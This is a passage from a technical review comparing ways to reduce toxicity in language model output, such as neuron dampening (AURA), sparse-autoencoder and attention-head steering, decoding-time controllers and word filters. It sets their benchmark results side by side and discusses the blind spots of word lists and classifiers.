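In the 2024 study, Suau's team lowered toxicity slightly in MPT-7B by zeroing a small number of expert neurons. Zeroing more than about 2,000 raised both perplexity and toxicity. Halving the activations worked better. The team could then change up to about 4,000 neurons and reduce the probability of toxicity by a factor of up to 2.3, while perplexity rose by 0.92. They suggest that a dampened neuron still passes on some information about the context, which later layers need. However, the number of neurons and the dampening factor both have to be tuned for each model.

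### Dampening in proportion to expertise

The team's main method, AURA (short for AUROC adaptation), removes both settings. It changes every neuron with an AUROC above 0.5 and multiplies its activation by

α = 1 − 2 · (AUROC − 0.5).

A neuron with an AUROC of 0.85 gets a factor of 1 − 2 · 0.35 = 0.30, so an activation of 2.0 becomes 0.6. A neuron with an AUROC of 0.52 gets a factor of 0.96, so its activation hardly changes. In the models the team examined, the best detectors had factors of roughly 0.2 to 0.3, so AURA did not silence any neuron completely.

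"Activation" here means the number before the layer applies its nonlinear function, and the function can magnify the change. In a GPT-2-style neuron, lowering that number from 2.0 to 0.6 lowers the neuron's output from 1.95 to 0.44. AURA also defines "neuron" more broadly than we did earlier, to cover the output of every linear layer outside the attention components.

Since the factors don't depend on the text, a developer can build them into the model permanently by multiplying the matching weight matrix rows and bias terms by them. The altered model runs at its normal speed and needs no special software. However, AURA, as published, has no strength setting, so someone who finds it too weak or too damaging can't adjust it.

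Suau's team tested AURA on 5,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, generating 25 continuations for each and scoring them with the RoBERTa classifier. The table compares AURA with zeroing. For each model, they searched for the best number of neurons to zero while keeping the rise in perplexity below 2.

| Model | Toxicity probability, no controller | AURA | Zeroing | Perplexity, no controller | AURA | Zeroing |
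|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 0.382 | 0.180 | 0.346 | 9.00 | 9.52 | 8.99 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.395 | 0.243 | 0.389 | 7.39 | 7.63 | 7.38 |
| MPT-7B | 0.333 | 0.187 | 0.290 | 5.98 | 6.32 | 6.04 |
| MPT-30B | 0.392 | 0.240 | 0.341 | 5.72 | 5.98 | 5.78 |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 0.379 | 0.218 | 0.131 | 5.98 | 7.96 | 7.92 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.380 | 0.173 | 0.103 | 6.24 | 6.96 | 6.78 |

AURA reduced the toxicity probability by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2. It worked much better on non-toxic prompts than on toxic ones. In Falcon-7B, the probability fell from 0.286 to 0.087 on non-toxic prompts but only from 0.737 to 0.522 on toxic prompts.

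The comments used to identify the expert neurons and the data used to train the classifier both come from Jigsaw, so AURA may score well partly because both reflect the same idea of what is toxic. The human evaluation offers some reassurance, since raters found AURA's continuations about half as toxic as the original model's on average.

AURA also changed how models answer factual questions. Falcon-7B's score on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, fell from 38.2% to 22.7%. Some of that drop comes from the scoring, which requires an exact match. Asked where baseball's Orioles come from, the original model answered "Baltimore" and the altered one "The Orioles come from Baltimore", which counted as wrong. When the team accepted answers that contained the original model's answer, the drop shrank from 15.5 points to about 9, which is still a substantial side effect.

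The labelled sentences limit what AURA can remove. It failed against a few prompts that told the model to be unethical and foolish. Suau and colleagues point out that comments labelled as toxic don't necessarily capture either quality. They expect AURA to work for any concept that a set of sentences can represent, but they tested it only on toxicity. To remove medical advice, for example, a company would have to collect its own sentences and repeat the evaluation.

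### Where zeroing fails and where it wins

An ablation test, which replaces parts of a method one at a time, shows why AURA scales its dampening. All figures are for MPT-7B, which has a perplexity of 5.98 without a controller.

| Change | Neurons changed | Toxicity probability divided by | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | all with AUROC above 0.5 | not reported | over 1,000 |
| Dampening by the best constant factor | all with AUROC above 0.5 | not reported | over 1,000 |
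| Zeroing | best number | 1.1 | 6.04 |
| Dampening by the best constant factor | best number | 2.3 | 6.90 |
| AURA | all with AUROC above 0.5 | 1.8 | 6.32 |

A perplexity above 1,000 means that the model can no longer predict ordinary English. Much of this damage occurs because many neurons fall into the group by chance. On a finite set of sentences, a neuron unrelated to toxicity is about as likely to score slightly above 0.5 as slightly below it. The group therefore includes a large part of the network, most of it irrelevant to toxicity, and zeroing it removes functions the model needs for everything else. AURA can include these neurons safely because it barely changes them.

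The table also shows that constant dampening with well-chosen settings reduced toxicity more than AURA did, but raised perplexity more. AURA's advantage is that it doesn't require a search for those settings.

In Llama-2 and Mistral, zeroing selected neurons reduced toxicity much more than AURA did, but it weakened Llama-2 in other ways. Llama-2's perplexity rose by 1.94, just under the limit of 2, and its TriviaQA score fell from 49.0% to 31.8%, compared with 46.4% under AURA. Mistral was harmed less. Its perplexity was lower than under AURA, and its average on five tests of common sense and knowledge was almost the same (56.9% against 57.2%), though its TriviaQA score fell more.

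Suau's team suspect that the design of the feed-forward layers explains the difference, but they didn't test this. Llama-2 and Mistral use a design called SwiGLU, in which each neuron computes two numbers from the stream and multiplies them together, while Falcon and MPT do not. Several newer model families also use SwiGLU, so it makes sense to try zeroing as well as AURA on current models rather than rely on the Falcon and MPT results.

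Fine-tuning can also work by reducing neuron activations. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained multilingual models with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic English continuations. In mGPT, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the toxicity probability averaged over 17 languages fell from 46.8% to 3.9%, while perplexity rose from 18.7 to 23.7. The researchers found value vectors that promote toxic words in several languages. Toxic prompts in different languages activated the same neurons, and training suppressed those activations. A neuron-level controller built from English sentences might therefore carry over to other languages, whereas a blocklist needs new entries for each one. But the toxicity figures come from fine-tuning, so they don't show how well dampening neurons alone would carry over.

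### Features from a sparse autoencoder

Expert neurons are useful only to the extent that single neurons correspond to concepts. Anthropic (2023) argued that they often don't, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to mixtures of apparently unrelated inputs. The standard example is a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate these mixtures. It takes the model's internal vector x, expands it into a much longer list h in which most entries are zero, and then reconstructs x from that list:

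h = σ(W(enc) · x + b(enc)), x̂ ≈ W(dec) · h + b(dec).

Here σ is a function that sets low values to zero, and the matrices W and the vectors b are learned in training. Each entry of h is a feature, and the matching column of W(dec) is the direction in which that feature moves the residual stream. For GPT-2 Small, the autoencoder turns 768 numbers into about 25,000 features.

Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Bad Tokens*, used these features to reduce toxicity in GPT-2 Small and in Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters. They fed each model a string of profane and derogatory terms, noted which features were active on the most tokens, and discarded irrelevant ones by hand, leaving 3 to 8 per layer.

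Switching a feature off means setting its entry in h to zero. Steering goes further and subtracts the feature's direction d from the residual stream:

x(new) = x − s · a(max) · d,

where s is the strength setting, between 0.5 and 2.5, and a(max) is the highest activation of the feature on the autoencoder's training data. Goyal's team compared three rules for when to subtract.

| Scheme | Tokens affected | Features used |
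|---|---|---|
| Constant | all tokens in every text | the single feature that gave the best result |
| Per input | all tokens, if any token in the text activates a toxic feature | the most active one |
| Per token | only the tokens that activate a toxic feature | every feature that the token activates |

A feature counts as active when it exceeds 10% of its maximum. In "The bastard sent him off and the crowd cheered", constant and per-input steering would change the stream at every word, while per-token steering would perhaps change it only at "bastard". In "The referee sent him off", only constant steering would change the stream.

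The team used the open classifier Detoxify to score the toxicity of one 20-token continuation for each of 1,199 challenging prompts, and GPT-4o-mini to judge the fluency of 250 continuations per setting. Switching features off had a moderate effect, lowering the average toxicity score by about 0.14 in GPT-2 and by 0.05 to 0.08 in Gemma. Steering could lower toxicity much more, but its side effects differed greatly between the two models.

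In GPT-2, constant steering at layer 5 brought toxicity close to zero at strengths of 2 and above, but these scores mean little because the judge rated nearly all continuations incoherent from a strength of 1.5. The size of the subtraction probably contributes to the incoherence. At a strength of 1, constant steering subtracts the feature's highest observed activation, even from tokens where the feature is absent. The residual stream then takes values that rarely or never reached later layers in training. Per-input and per-token steering mostly preserved fluency but removed less toxicity.

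In Gemma-2-2B, constant steering lowered the average toxicity score to 0.11 at a strength of 2.5, and the share of fluent text stayed about the same as without steering. At strengths of 1.5 and above, it reduced toxicity more than prompting, DPO and three other methods. Only per-input steering at layer 20 with a strength of 2.5 produced noticeably more incoherent text. Goyal and colleagues don't know why steering harmed fluency so much less in Gemma. Gemma is a larger model, but its autoencoder also uses a different function for σ, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences.

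In GPT-2, per-token steering did worse than per-input steering by 0.05 to 0.12. One possible reason is that the team found the features by showing the model toxic words. Such features may become active only after a toxic word appears, which is too late to prevent it.

Both models performed about as well on standard benchmarks as before, even at the maximum steering strength. Goyal's team conclude that steering leaves a model's knowledge intact. But these benchmarks can miss damage to a model's writing, because they only test whether it can choose between given answers. At maximum strength, GPT-2 could hardly write a coherent sentence, yet its scores barely changed.

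Average toxicity after steering Gemma was 0.062 higher with an autoencoder of about 65,000 features than with one of 16,000. The larger autoencoder had split broad toxic features into narrower ones, so steering with any one of them missed the rest. Adding the directions of all the toxic features together reduced the difference to 0.01.

### Steering attention heads

Controllers can also act on attention. Each attention component consists of several heads, which gather information from earlier tokens separately. *CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) selects heads by estimating how far each is both necessary and sufficient for toxicity, meaning that the toxic label would appear with the head's signal and disappear without it. It then shifts the output of the selected heads by the average difference between non-toxic and toxic versions of the same sentences. A local variant calculates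 this difference from the examples most similar to the current input, since threats and sneers may need different corrections.

At best, the method reduced toxicity by 5.34% more than the alternatives, which is a modest gain. The estimate of necessity and sufficiency also depends on a statistical model of the activations, and Wang's team don't claim that it fully identifies causes inside the network.

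### Side effects of changing one neuron

Changing one neuron would have no side effects if the neuron had only one role and the model needed that role only for the unwanted attribute. Recent work has made the first condition look much more plausible than it did in 2023.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main role, and another 7% have two related ones. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata credits better tools and newer models for the change. In this account, many neurons that seem to mix roles have an original role plus later extensions of it. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and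 finally "do it yourself".

The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns that it depends on what counts as one role and on how many weak activations are included. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. These weak activations matter for controllers because dampening a neuron scales them down along with the strong ones.

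The weak activations may have little effect, however. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of activations in these sub-networks raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single or dominant role, but some were genuinely polysemantic. One neuron for Colorado occasionally had a separate role involving tornadoes.

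Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, examined what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But a neuron can add the same output in unrelated contexts. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the Gospel writer John. Dampening it to discourage talk of password cracking would also weaken an answer about the Bible.

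The example shows a weakness in how AURA chooses neurons. The AUROC measures only what activates a neuron, but the side effects of dampening it depend on what the neuron adds and where else the model uses it. AURA also scores a neuron by its highest activation but dampens its positive and negative values alike. If the two signs have different roles, as Cammarata's separate count allows, AURA may weaken a role that its score doesn't measure.

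Selecting neurons by both what activates them and what they contribute seems to work reasonably well for steering. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) did this and found that the chosen neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did. This fits the finding by Arora and colleagues that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a set of features as a sparse autoencoder's. If so, training an autoencoder may often be unnecessary.

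The second condition, that the model needs the neuron only for the unwanted attribute, is harder to meet. Even a neuron that only promoted insults would be useful for writing a villain's dialogue or summarising a harassment complaint, and dampening it would affect those texts too, however well researchers understood its role.

A single neuron also rarely controls much. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and the methods that reduced toxicity most in MPT-7B changed thousands. Small side effects can add up across that many changes, as the loss on TriviaQA suggests.

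Larger models may make this harder. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep active on each token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number, which rose in the Gemma 3 family from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. In two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the models sort tokens between sub-networks. The study counted how many neurons matter at once, not how many roles each one has, so it doesn't refute Cammarata's estimate. But it does suggest that an attribute in a large model may depend on more neurons than anyone could check by hand.

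A further risk of steering vectors is that their effect can change with the strength setting. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths, and two vectors that each steer towards one task but together produce a third, unrelated one. Hewitt trained these vectors specifically to have these effects, so ordinary steering vectors may be much more predictable. Still, because doubling the strength need not produce more of the same effect, a developer who changes the setting, or combines a vector against toxicity with one for style, has to repeat the evaluation.

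## Comparing the three families on the same prompts

Most tests of a controller compare it with the uncontrolled model or with similar controllers. Three experiments ran different kinds of controllers on the same prompts, and only one covered all three families. All three experiments concern toxicity and used versions of GPT-2, so they show how the methods ranked on old base models. The effects may be much larger or smaller on current models.

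### Filtering, reweighting and further training in 2020

Gehman and colleagues tested five methods on RealToxicityPrompts. The word filter, vocabulary shifting (which uses a fixed score for each token) and PPLM (which uses gradients from a classifier) act during generation. The other two methods train GPT-2 further, one on only non-toxic documents and the other on a mixture of toxic and non-toxic documents, each starting with a label that says which it is. The second method then puts the non-toxic label in front of every prompt.

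| Controller | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Same, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Same, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Further training with labels | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| Vocabulary shifting | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Word filter | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Further training on clean text | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
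| PPLM | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.17 |

The word filter and vocabulary shifting are practically tied, and which one ranks higher depends on the column. The filter also did slightly better than further training with labels, although it needs no training.

Further training on clean text worked much better than the filter. Perspective both chose the clean documents and graded the output, which may exaggerate the improvement, but the gap is large. Even after this training, 59% of toxic prompts led to at least one toxic continuation. For 327 prompts, every model in the study, with or without a controller, wrote a continuation that scored at least 0.9 for toxicity.

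### Why PPLM's first place is doubtful

PPLM has the best score in every column, but a year later Liu and colleagues found that it had almost no effect. They used only non-toxic prompts, so the two studies are comparable only on their figures for non-toxic prompts.

| | 2020 test | 2021 test |
|---|---|---|
| Model with PPLM | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large |
| Model without PPLM | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Large |
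| Sampling with PPLM | top-k, k = 10 | top-p, p = 0.9 |
| Sampling without PPLM | top-p, p = 0.9 | top-p, p = 0.9 |
| Continuations per prompt with PPLM | 10 | 25 |
| Continuations per prompt without PPLM | 25 | 25 |
| PPLM's step size | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Expected maximum toxicity | 0.51 to 0.32 | 0.527 to 0.520 |
| Toxicity probability | 0.48 to 0.17 | 0.520 to 0.518 |

In the 2020 test, PPLM differed from its baseline in model size, sampling and number of continuations, as well as in the controller. Model size probably matters least, because Gehman's team found GPT-2 Small and Medium about equally toxic.

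The number of continuations matters more. The earlier calculation showed that it could explain most of PPLM's advantage on non-toxic prompts. On toxic prompts, the same calculation gives uncontrolled GPT-2 a score between 0.57 and 0.88 with 10 continuations. PPLM scored 0.49, so something else must have contributed there.

That could be due to PPLM itself or to the sampling. Keeping only the ten most likely tokens usually rules out insults after an innocuous prompt, but after a toxic prompt insults may well be among the ten. The 2020 comparison doesn't include a fair baseline, which would have been GPT-2 Medium without PPLM, with top-k at 10 and 10 continuations per prompt.

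The 2021 test used the same model, sampling and number of continuations with and without PPLM, so its estimate is more trustworthy. It isn't conclusive, though, because Liu's team had to retrain PPLM's classifier for the larger model and chose the step size and number of updates after a trial on just 20 prompts.

A third result supports the same conclusion. *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization* (Yang, Yi and colleagues, 2022) tested PPLM on 175 prompts that mention a man or a woman, plus a copy of each with the gender swapped. PPLM lowered GPT-2 Large's expected maximum toxicity only from 0.628 to 0.622. But Yang's team copied their other PPLM figures from the 2021 paper, and if they also copied its settings, this is not an independent check.

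PPLM's classifier itself seems to work. Yang and colleagues used it in their own method, UDDIA, which adjusts a small set of the model's parameters during generation instead of the stored keys and values. On the 10,000 prompts from the 2021 test, UDDIA lowered GPT-2 Large's toxicity probability from 0.520 to between 0.172 and 0.189, depending on a fluency setting. PPLM's failure on the same model therefore probably lies in how it applies the classifier's gradients, or in the settings.

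Without PPLM, the 2020 ranking shows only that further training on clean text beat the word filter, vocabulary shifting, and further training with labels. PPLM was the only method in that study that reweighted tokens according to context, so the study is no longer good evidence that a learned decoding-time controller beats a word filter.

### All three families on the hardest prompts

Of the studies found, only the one by Geva and colleagues covers all three families. They compared the same word filter with self-debiasing, which uses the model's own response to a description of toxic text, and with their own method, which holds ten neurons at a high activation. They used the 1,225 challenging prompts and measured the share of completions that Perspective scored above 0.5 for toxicity and for five narrower attributes.

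| Attribute | No controller | Word filter | Self-debiasing | Ten hand-picked neurons | Ten automatically picked neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 58.5% | 46.9% | 37.2% | 30.8% | 52.7% |
| Severe toxicity | 49.2% | 32.4% | 26.4% | 24.8% | 44.0% |
| Profanity | 52.5% | 32.3% | 32.0% | 27.9% | 47.6% |
| Sexually explicit | 34.1% | 21.9% | 21.7% | 20.4% | 33.2% |
| Identity attack | 16.8% | 14.7% | 8.4% | 8.8% | 15.3% |
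| Threat | 16.4% | 16.3% | 7.8% | 6.0% | 13.3% |
| Perplexity | 21.7 | not given | 23.9 | 25.3 | 23.8 |

The word filter cut toxic completions by 20%, self-debiasing by 37% and the hand-picked neurons by 47%. The filter's results varied widely by attribute. It cut profanity by 38%, and against both profanity and sexually explicit text it did as well as self-debiasing and nearly as well as the hand-picked neurons. But it cut threats by less than 1%, while the other two methods more than halved them. Identity attacks, which insult people for belonging to a group, fell by 13% with the filter and by about half with the other two.

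This makes sense if profanity depends on particular words and threats mostly don't. So the right controller depends on which kind of toxicity the user wants to prevent. The filter wouldn't help a company worried about threats, but a company that only wants to keep swearwords out of its product would gain little from the learned methods in this table.

The filter also made some hostile text milder but not acceptable, because a sentence was often still an insult without its swearword. If every severely toxic completion also counts as toxic, the share of completions that were toxic but not severely toxic rose from 9.3% to 14.5%.

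The neuron-level result depends heavily on the choice of neurons. Automatically picked neurons cut toxicity by only 10%, half as much as the word filter, although they reduced threats by 19%. Someone else picking neurons by hand might get a weaker result than Geva's team did.

The test probably understates how well self-debiasing can work, because the method suits larger models better and Geva and colleagues ran it only at its default strength. At that setting, it raised perplexity by 2.2, compared with 3.6 for the hand-picked neurons. The two methods raised perplexity by fairly similar amounts per toxic completion removed. A stronger setting might have narrowed the gap.

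The prompts are also extreme, and more than half of GPT-2's completions were toxic. On ordinary prompts, where perhaps 3% of completions are toxic, the toxic ones may contain a different mix of swearing, threats and insults. The filter could then account for a larger or smaller share of the reduction in toxicity.

### AURA against DExperts

Neither of these studies includes DExperts, the strongest decoding-time controller in the 2021 comparison. Suau and colleagues compared it with AURA, which dampens each neuron according to how well that neuron detects toxic text. They used GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model, because the published experts for DExperts work only with GPT-2's vocabulary. They kept the same prompts, number of continuations and classifier as in their tests of AURA on larger models.

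| Controller | Toxicity probability, all prompts | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | Perplexity on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.382 | 0.751 | 0.282 | 29.07 |
| Zeroing selected neurons | 0.348 | 0.746 | 0.239 | 28.90 |
| DExperts | 0.321 | 0.697 | 0.222 | 30.55 |
| AURA | 0.289 | 0.679 | 0.183 | 28.11 |

AURA cut the toxicity probability by 24%, and DExperts cut it by 16%. AURA also lowered perplexity by 0.96, while DExperts raised it by 1.48. Both controllers and the RoBERTa classifier used to score their output were built using comments released by Jigsaw, so the choice of classifier doesn't obviously favour either controller.

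However, DExperts had cut the toxicity probability by about 75% in the 2021 test. Much of the difference probably comes from a limit that Suau's team set on Wikipedia perplexity. They tried several weights for DExperts and reported the best result among those that raised perplexity by less than 2. The 2021 test had no such limit, and its human raters still found DExperts' text as fluent as plain GPT-2's. The limit may therefore have excluded settings that readers would accept.

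So the result only supports the claim that AURA removes more toxicity than DExperts when a user can tolerate very little change in how the model predicts ordinary text. It doesn't establish which method is better for a user who wants toxicity as low as possible. DExperts can be made stronger for that purpose, unlike the published version of AURA.

The choice of GPT2-XL also put AURA at a disadvantage. Of the models that Suau and colleagues examined, GPT2-XL had the weakest toxicity detectors, and AURA had its smallest effect on it. When people compared GPT2-XL's continuations with and without AURA, they found the AURA version less toxic in 28% of cases and the original less toxic in 23%, a difference they would hardly notice in use. The averages across all seven models were 35% and 14%. The raters didn't compare AURA with DExperts.

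AURA also has the advantage of adding no computation or memory use during generation. Yang's team measured 11.5 GiB of memory for DExperts with GPT-2 Large, compared with 4.5 GiB for GPT-2 Large alone.

Suau and colleagues' second benchmark, HONEST, measures the share of completions that contain words from a lexicon of hurtful terms. AURA lowered that share from 0.228 to 0.184, and DExperts lowered it to 0.204. A word filter loaded with the same lexicon would score close to zero on this benchmark, whatever else the model wrote. The study did not include a word filter, so it doesn't show how either controller compares with one.

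### The word filter's missing perplexity

Gehman's team and Geva's team both give perplexities for most of their methods but not for the word filter. Neither explains the omission. It is probably because a filtered model gives banned words zero probability, so its perplexity is infinite on any test text that contains one.

This is an inference, but it fits the data. Gehman and colleagues measured perplexity on held-out text from the web pages used to train GPT-2. They estimated that 4.3% of the documents in that collection are toxic, so a sample would almost certainly contain some blocklisted words. Geva's team probably had the same problem.

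The hand-picked neurons removed more toxicity than the filter but raised perplexity by 3.6 points, and there is no perplexity figure for the filter to compare with that. An outside model could have provided one by scoring the filtered output, as Ahmed's team did for Llama3-8B, though human ratings of the filtered text would be better still.

### Why the numbers don't combine into one ranking

It is tempting to put all these percentages in a single table. The designs differ too much for that.

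| | 2020 comparison | 2022 comparison | 2024 comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT2-XL |
| Prompts | about 100,000, toxic and non-toxic | 1,225 challenging ones | 5,000 random ones |
| Measure | worst of 25 continuations | share of toxic completions | at least one toxic continuation in 25 |
| Classifier | Perspective | Perspective | RoBERTa |
| Word filter included | yes | yes | no |

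The choice of measure alone can change how large an effect appears. On toxic prompts in 2020, the word filter lowered the toxicity probability, which is the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic, from 0.88 to 0.81, a cut of 8%. In 2022, it cut the share of toxic completions by 20%. If every prompt carried the same risk, the 2020 result would mean that the share of toxic continuations fell from 8.1% to 6.4%, a cut of 21%, so the two studies may have found nearly the same effect.

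The reverse conversion changes the figures more. Under the same assumption, every column in the 2022 table would have a toxicity probability above 99.9% over 25 continuations, so the best and worst controllers would look equally useless. Both conversions are rough because real prompts differ in risk, but they show that a toxicity percentage means little without the number of continuations it covers.

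Gehman's team and Liu's team both tested further training on clean text, with 25 continuations per prompt and the same sampling, which allows a rough comparison of the other methods in the two studies. On non-toxic prompts, this training cut the toxicity probability by 52% in the first study and by 31% in the second, so changing the model and the sample of prompts can apparently shift a result by about 20 percentage points. The word filter cut the probability by 10% in the first study, and DExperts cut it by 75% in the second. That gap is wide enough that DExperts would very probably beat the filter in a direct test.

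Smaller gaps don't hold up under this kind of comparison, and other links between studies are weaker than they look. Yang and colleagues, for example, ran both self-debiasing and DExperts on their gendered prompts. The toxicity probability fell from 0.714 to 0.600 with self-debiasing and to 0.197 with DExperts. These results don't reliably connect DExperts with the 2022 comparison, because Yang's team used self-debiasing to reduce gender bias, which makes its score a poor guide to how well it removes toxicity.

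### Newer comparisons leave out the word filter

A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that compares a word filter applied during generation with learned controllers for toxicity on a current model. The closest studies each lack one of these elements.

The baselines in *UniDetox* (2025) include DExperts with only an anti-expert and LM-Steer, which applies a learned change to the vectors that represent tokens. Goyal and colleagues compared their feature steering with LM-Steer, DPO and prompting, among others. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) includes a decoding-time controller that uses a reward model and a baseline called word filtering, which removes documents with listed words from the training data. The trained model can still write any word. Paech and colleagues banned words during generation on a newer model, Gemma-3-12B, but their lists contained overused phrases.

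The most useful recent comparison covers only learned methods. In *Projecting Out the Malice*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested several on models released in 2024 and 2025, including Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. They used the challenging prompts and averaged Detoxify's toxicity scores for the first ten tokens of each continuation.

| Method | Qwen3-8B: toxicity | Qwen3-8B: perplexity | Llama 3.1-8B: toxicity | Llama 3.1-8B: perplexity |
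|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.452 | 10.60 | 0.427 | 9.71 |
| DPO | 0.392 | 11.28 | 0.275 | 10.71 |
| SafeDecoding | 0.339 | 14.95 | 0.322 | 13.52 |
| ProFS | 0.317 | 12.47 | 0.296 | 11.59 |
| GLOSS | 0.253 | 11.38 | 0.245 | 11.16 |

SafeDecoding is a decoding-time controller. ProFS and GLOSS (the team's own method) remove directions associated with toxicity from the model's weights, so they are related to neuron-level control. On both models, they reduced toxicity more than SafeDecoding did and raised perplexity less. But SafeDecoding's developers built it to resist jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules), so it isn't the best representative of its family for this task. The table therefore doesn't show that changing a model's internals generally works better than reweighting its output.

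Duan and colleagues also tested the simplest neuron-level method, switching off the 500 value vectors most closely associated with toxicity, on small models. This lowered the average score by only 0.08 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.04 in Qwen3-0.6B. They attribute the small effect to the remaining vectors, which can still add up to the same toxic direction. A vector that promotes harmless words can also promote swearwords when its neuron's activation is negative.

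GLOSS removes the direction itself. It starts from 500 pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences and finds the directions in which the feed-forward outputs for the two differ most. It then gives each direction v a score,

score(v) = (number of v's top m tokens that are on a blocklist) / m,

keeps the high-scoring directions from all layers, and combines them into one set. Finally, it changes each feed-forward output matrix W to

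W(new) = (I − P) · W,

where P is the projection onto those directions and I is the identity matrix. After this change, no feed-forward neuron can write anything along them.

The blocklist in the scoring step comes from the 2020 study by Gehman's team. The comparison has no word filter, but its best weight-editing method uses this list to help decide what to remove. When Duan's team left out the scoring step on Qwen3-8B, toxicity rose from 0.253 to 0.298 and perplexity from 11.38 to 15.24. They note that a classifier's scores could replace the list, which would matter for attributes that have no obvious vocabulary.

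## What word lists and classifiers misjudge, and why lists remain the baseline

A controller can let unwanted text through or block acceptable text. Word lists make both mistakes because they ignore context. Learned controllers use context, but they are trained on labelled examples in which certain words often accompany toxicity, so they repeat many of the same mistakes.

### Hostile text without listed words

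A word list can miss most hateful statements, as the *ToxiGen* dataset shows. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) built it by having GPT-3 write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, roughly half of them hateful and half harmless. One hateful statement describes a group of people as "bred to be good at sports and entertainment, but not much else". Of all the statements, 98.2% contained no word from a public list of profanities and slurs. Among the hateful ones, the share ranged from 93.9% to 99.8%, depending on the group.

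A list would therefore miss nearly all the hate in ToxiGen. But the team designed its prompts to produce such text, so the dataset doesn't show how common it is elsewhere. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) reports that about 35% of the toxic sentences in a large Jigsaw dataset are implicit, as are 34% of the offensive ones in OffensEval. The share is 87% in a dataset built to study implicit hate. Even a perfect list of offensive words would probably miss about a third of ordinary toxic comments.

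Commercial classifiers miss much of this text too. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five moderation services in 2024. On ToxiGen, the services missed between 33% (OpenAI) and 75% (Perspective) of the hateful statements. On Civil Comments, which contains longer and more explicit comments, Perspective missed only 21%. Positive words such as "lucky" and "health" often made a service more likely to pass a hateful statement.

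Perspective scored hateful ToxiGen statements higher than harmless ones about 83% of the time, so a lower cut-off would catch more of the hateful ones. At the cut-off used in the audit, it flagged only 1.2% of the harmless statements.

These error rates also make the result of the DExperts test by Surana and colleagues uncertain. Perspective flagged 1.5% of the continuations of ToxiGen prompts, and all of those flags could be mistakes, since it flags nearly the same percentage of harmless statements. But if every flag was correct and Perspective missed three quarters of the hateful continuations, about 6% of the continuations were hateful.

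Classifiers can at least learn to recognise more implicit hate. Hartvigsen's team fine-tuned HateBERT, a classifier for abusive language, on ToxiGen and tested it on text from other sources. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a hateful text above a harmless one, rose from 0.60 to 0.71 on a dataset of social media posts and from 0.47 to 0.66 on a dataset of texts that people wrote to fool classifiers. A word list can't improve this way because these texts contain no offensive words to add to it.

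### Variants of a banned word

A model can also get past a list by writing a different form of a banned word. Jon, Variš and colleagues measured this in English-to-Czech translation in *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation* (2023). They trained a model to read a list of banned words along with each sentence. The list contained words that appeared in the model's first translation but not in a human translation. In the second translation, 9% of the banned words still appeared exactly as listed, and 34% appeared either as listed or in another grammatical form. In one sentence, the model replaced "diskusi", a form of the Czech word for discussion, with the alternative spelling "diskuzi".

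This model had only learned to follow bans, so the figures don't apply to a filter that enforces them. The team also tested such a filter on a smaller set of 50 source sentences. It discarded any candidate translation that contained a banned word. At its strictest setting, about 5% of the banned words still appeared. Differences in capitalisation or in how the tokenizer splits a word could explain this. In one of the team's examples, an opening quotation mark changed the split and let a banned word through.

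Banning words should be easier in English than in Czech, where words have many more forms. Translation also leaves fewer alternatives to a banned word than writing a story or a chat reply does, because the meaning is fixed. Training the model on word stems instead of full words still let 39% of the banned words come back in some form. People can also disguise words deliberately to defeat a list, and no fixed list anticipates every disguise.

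### Harmless text with listed words

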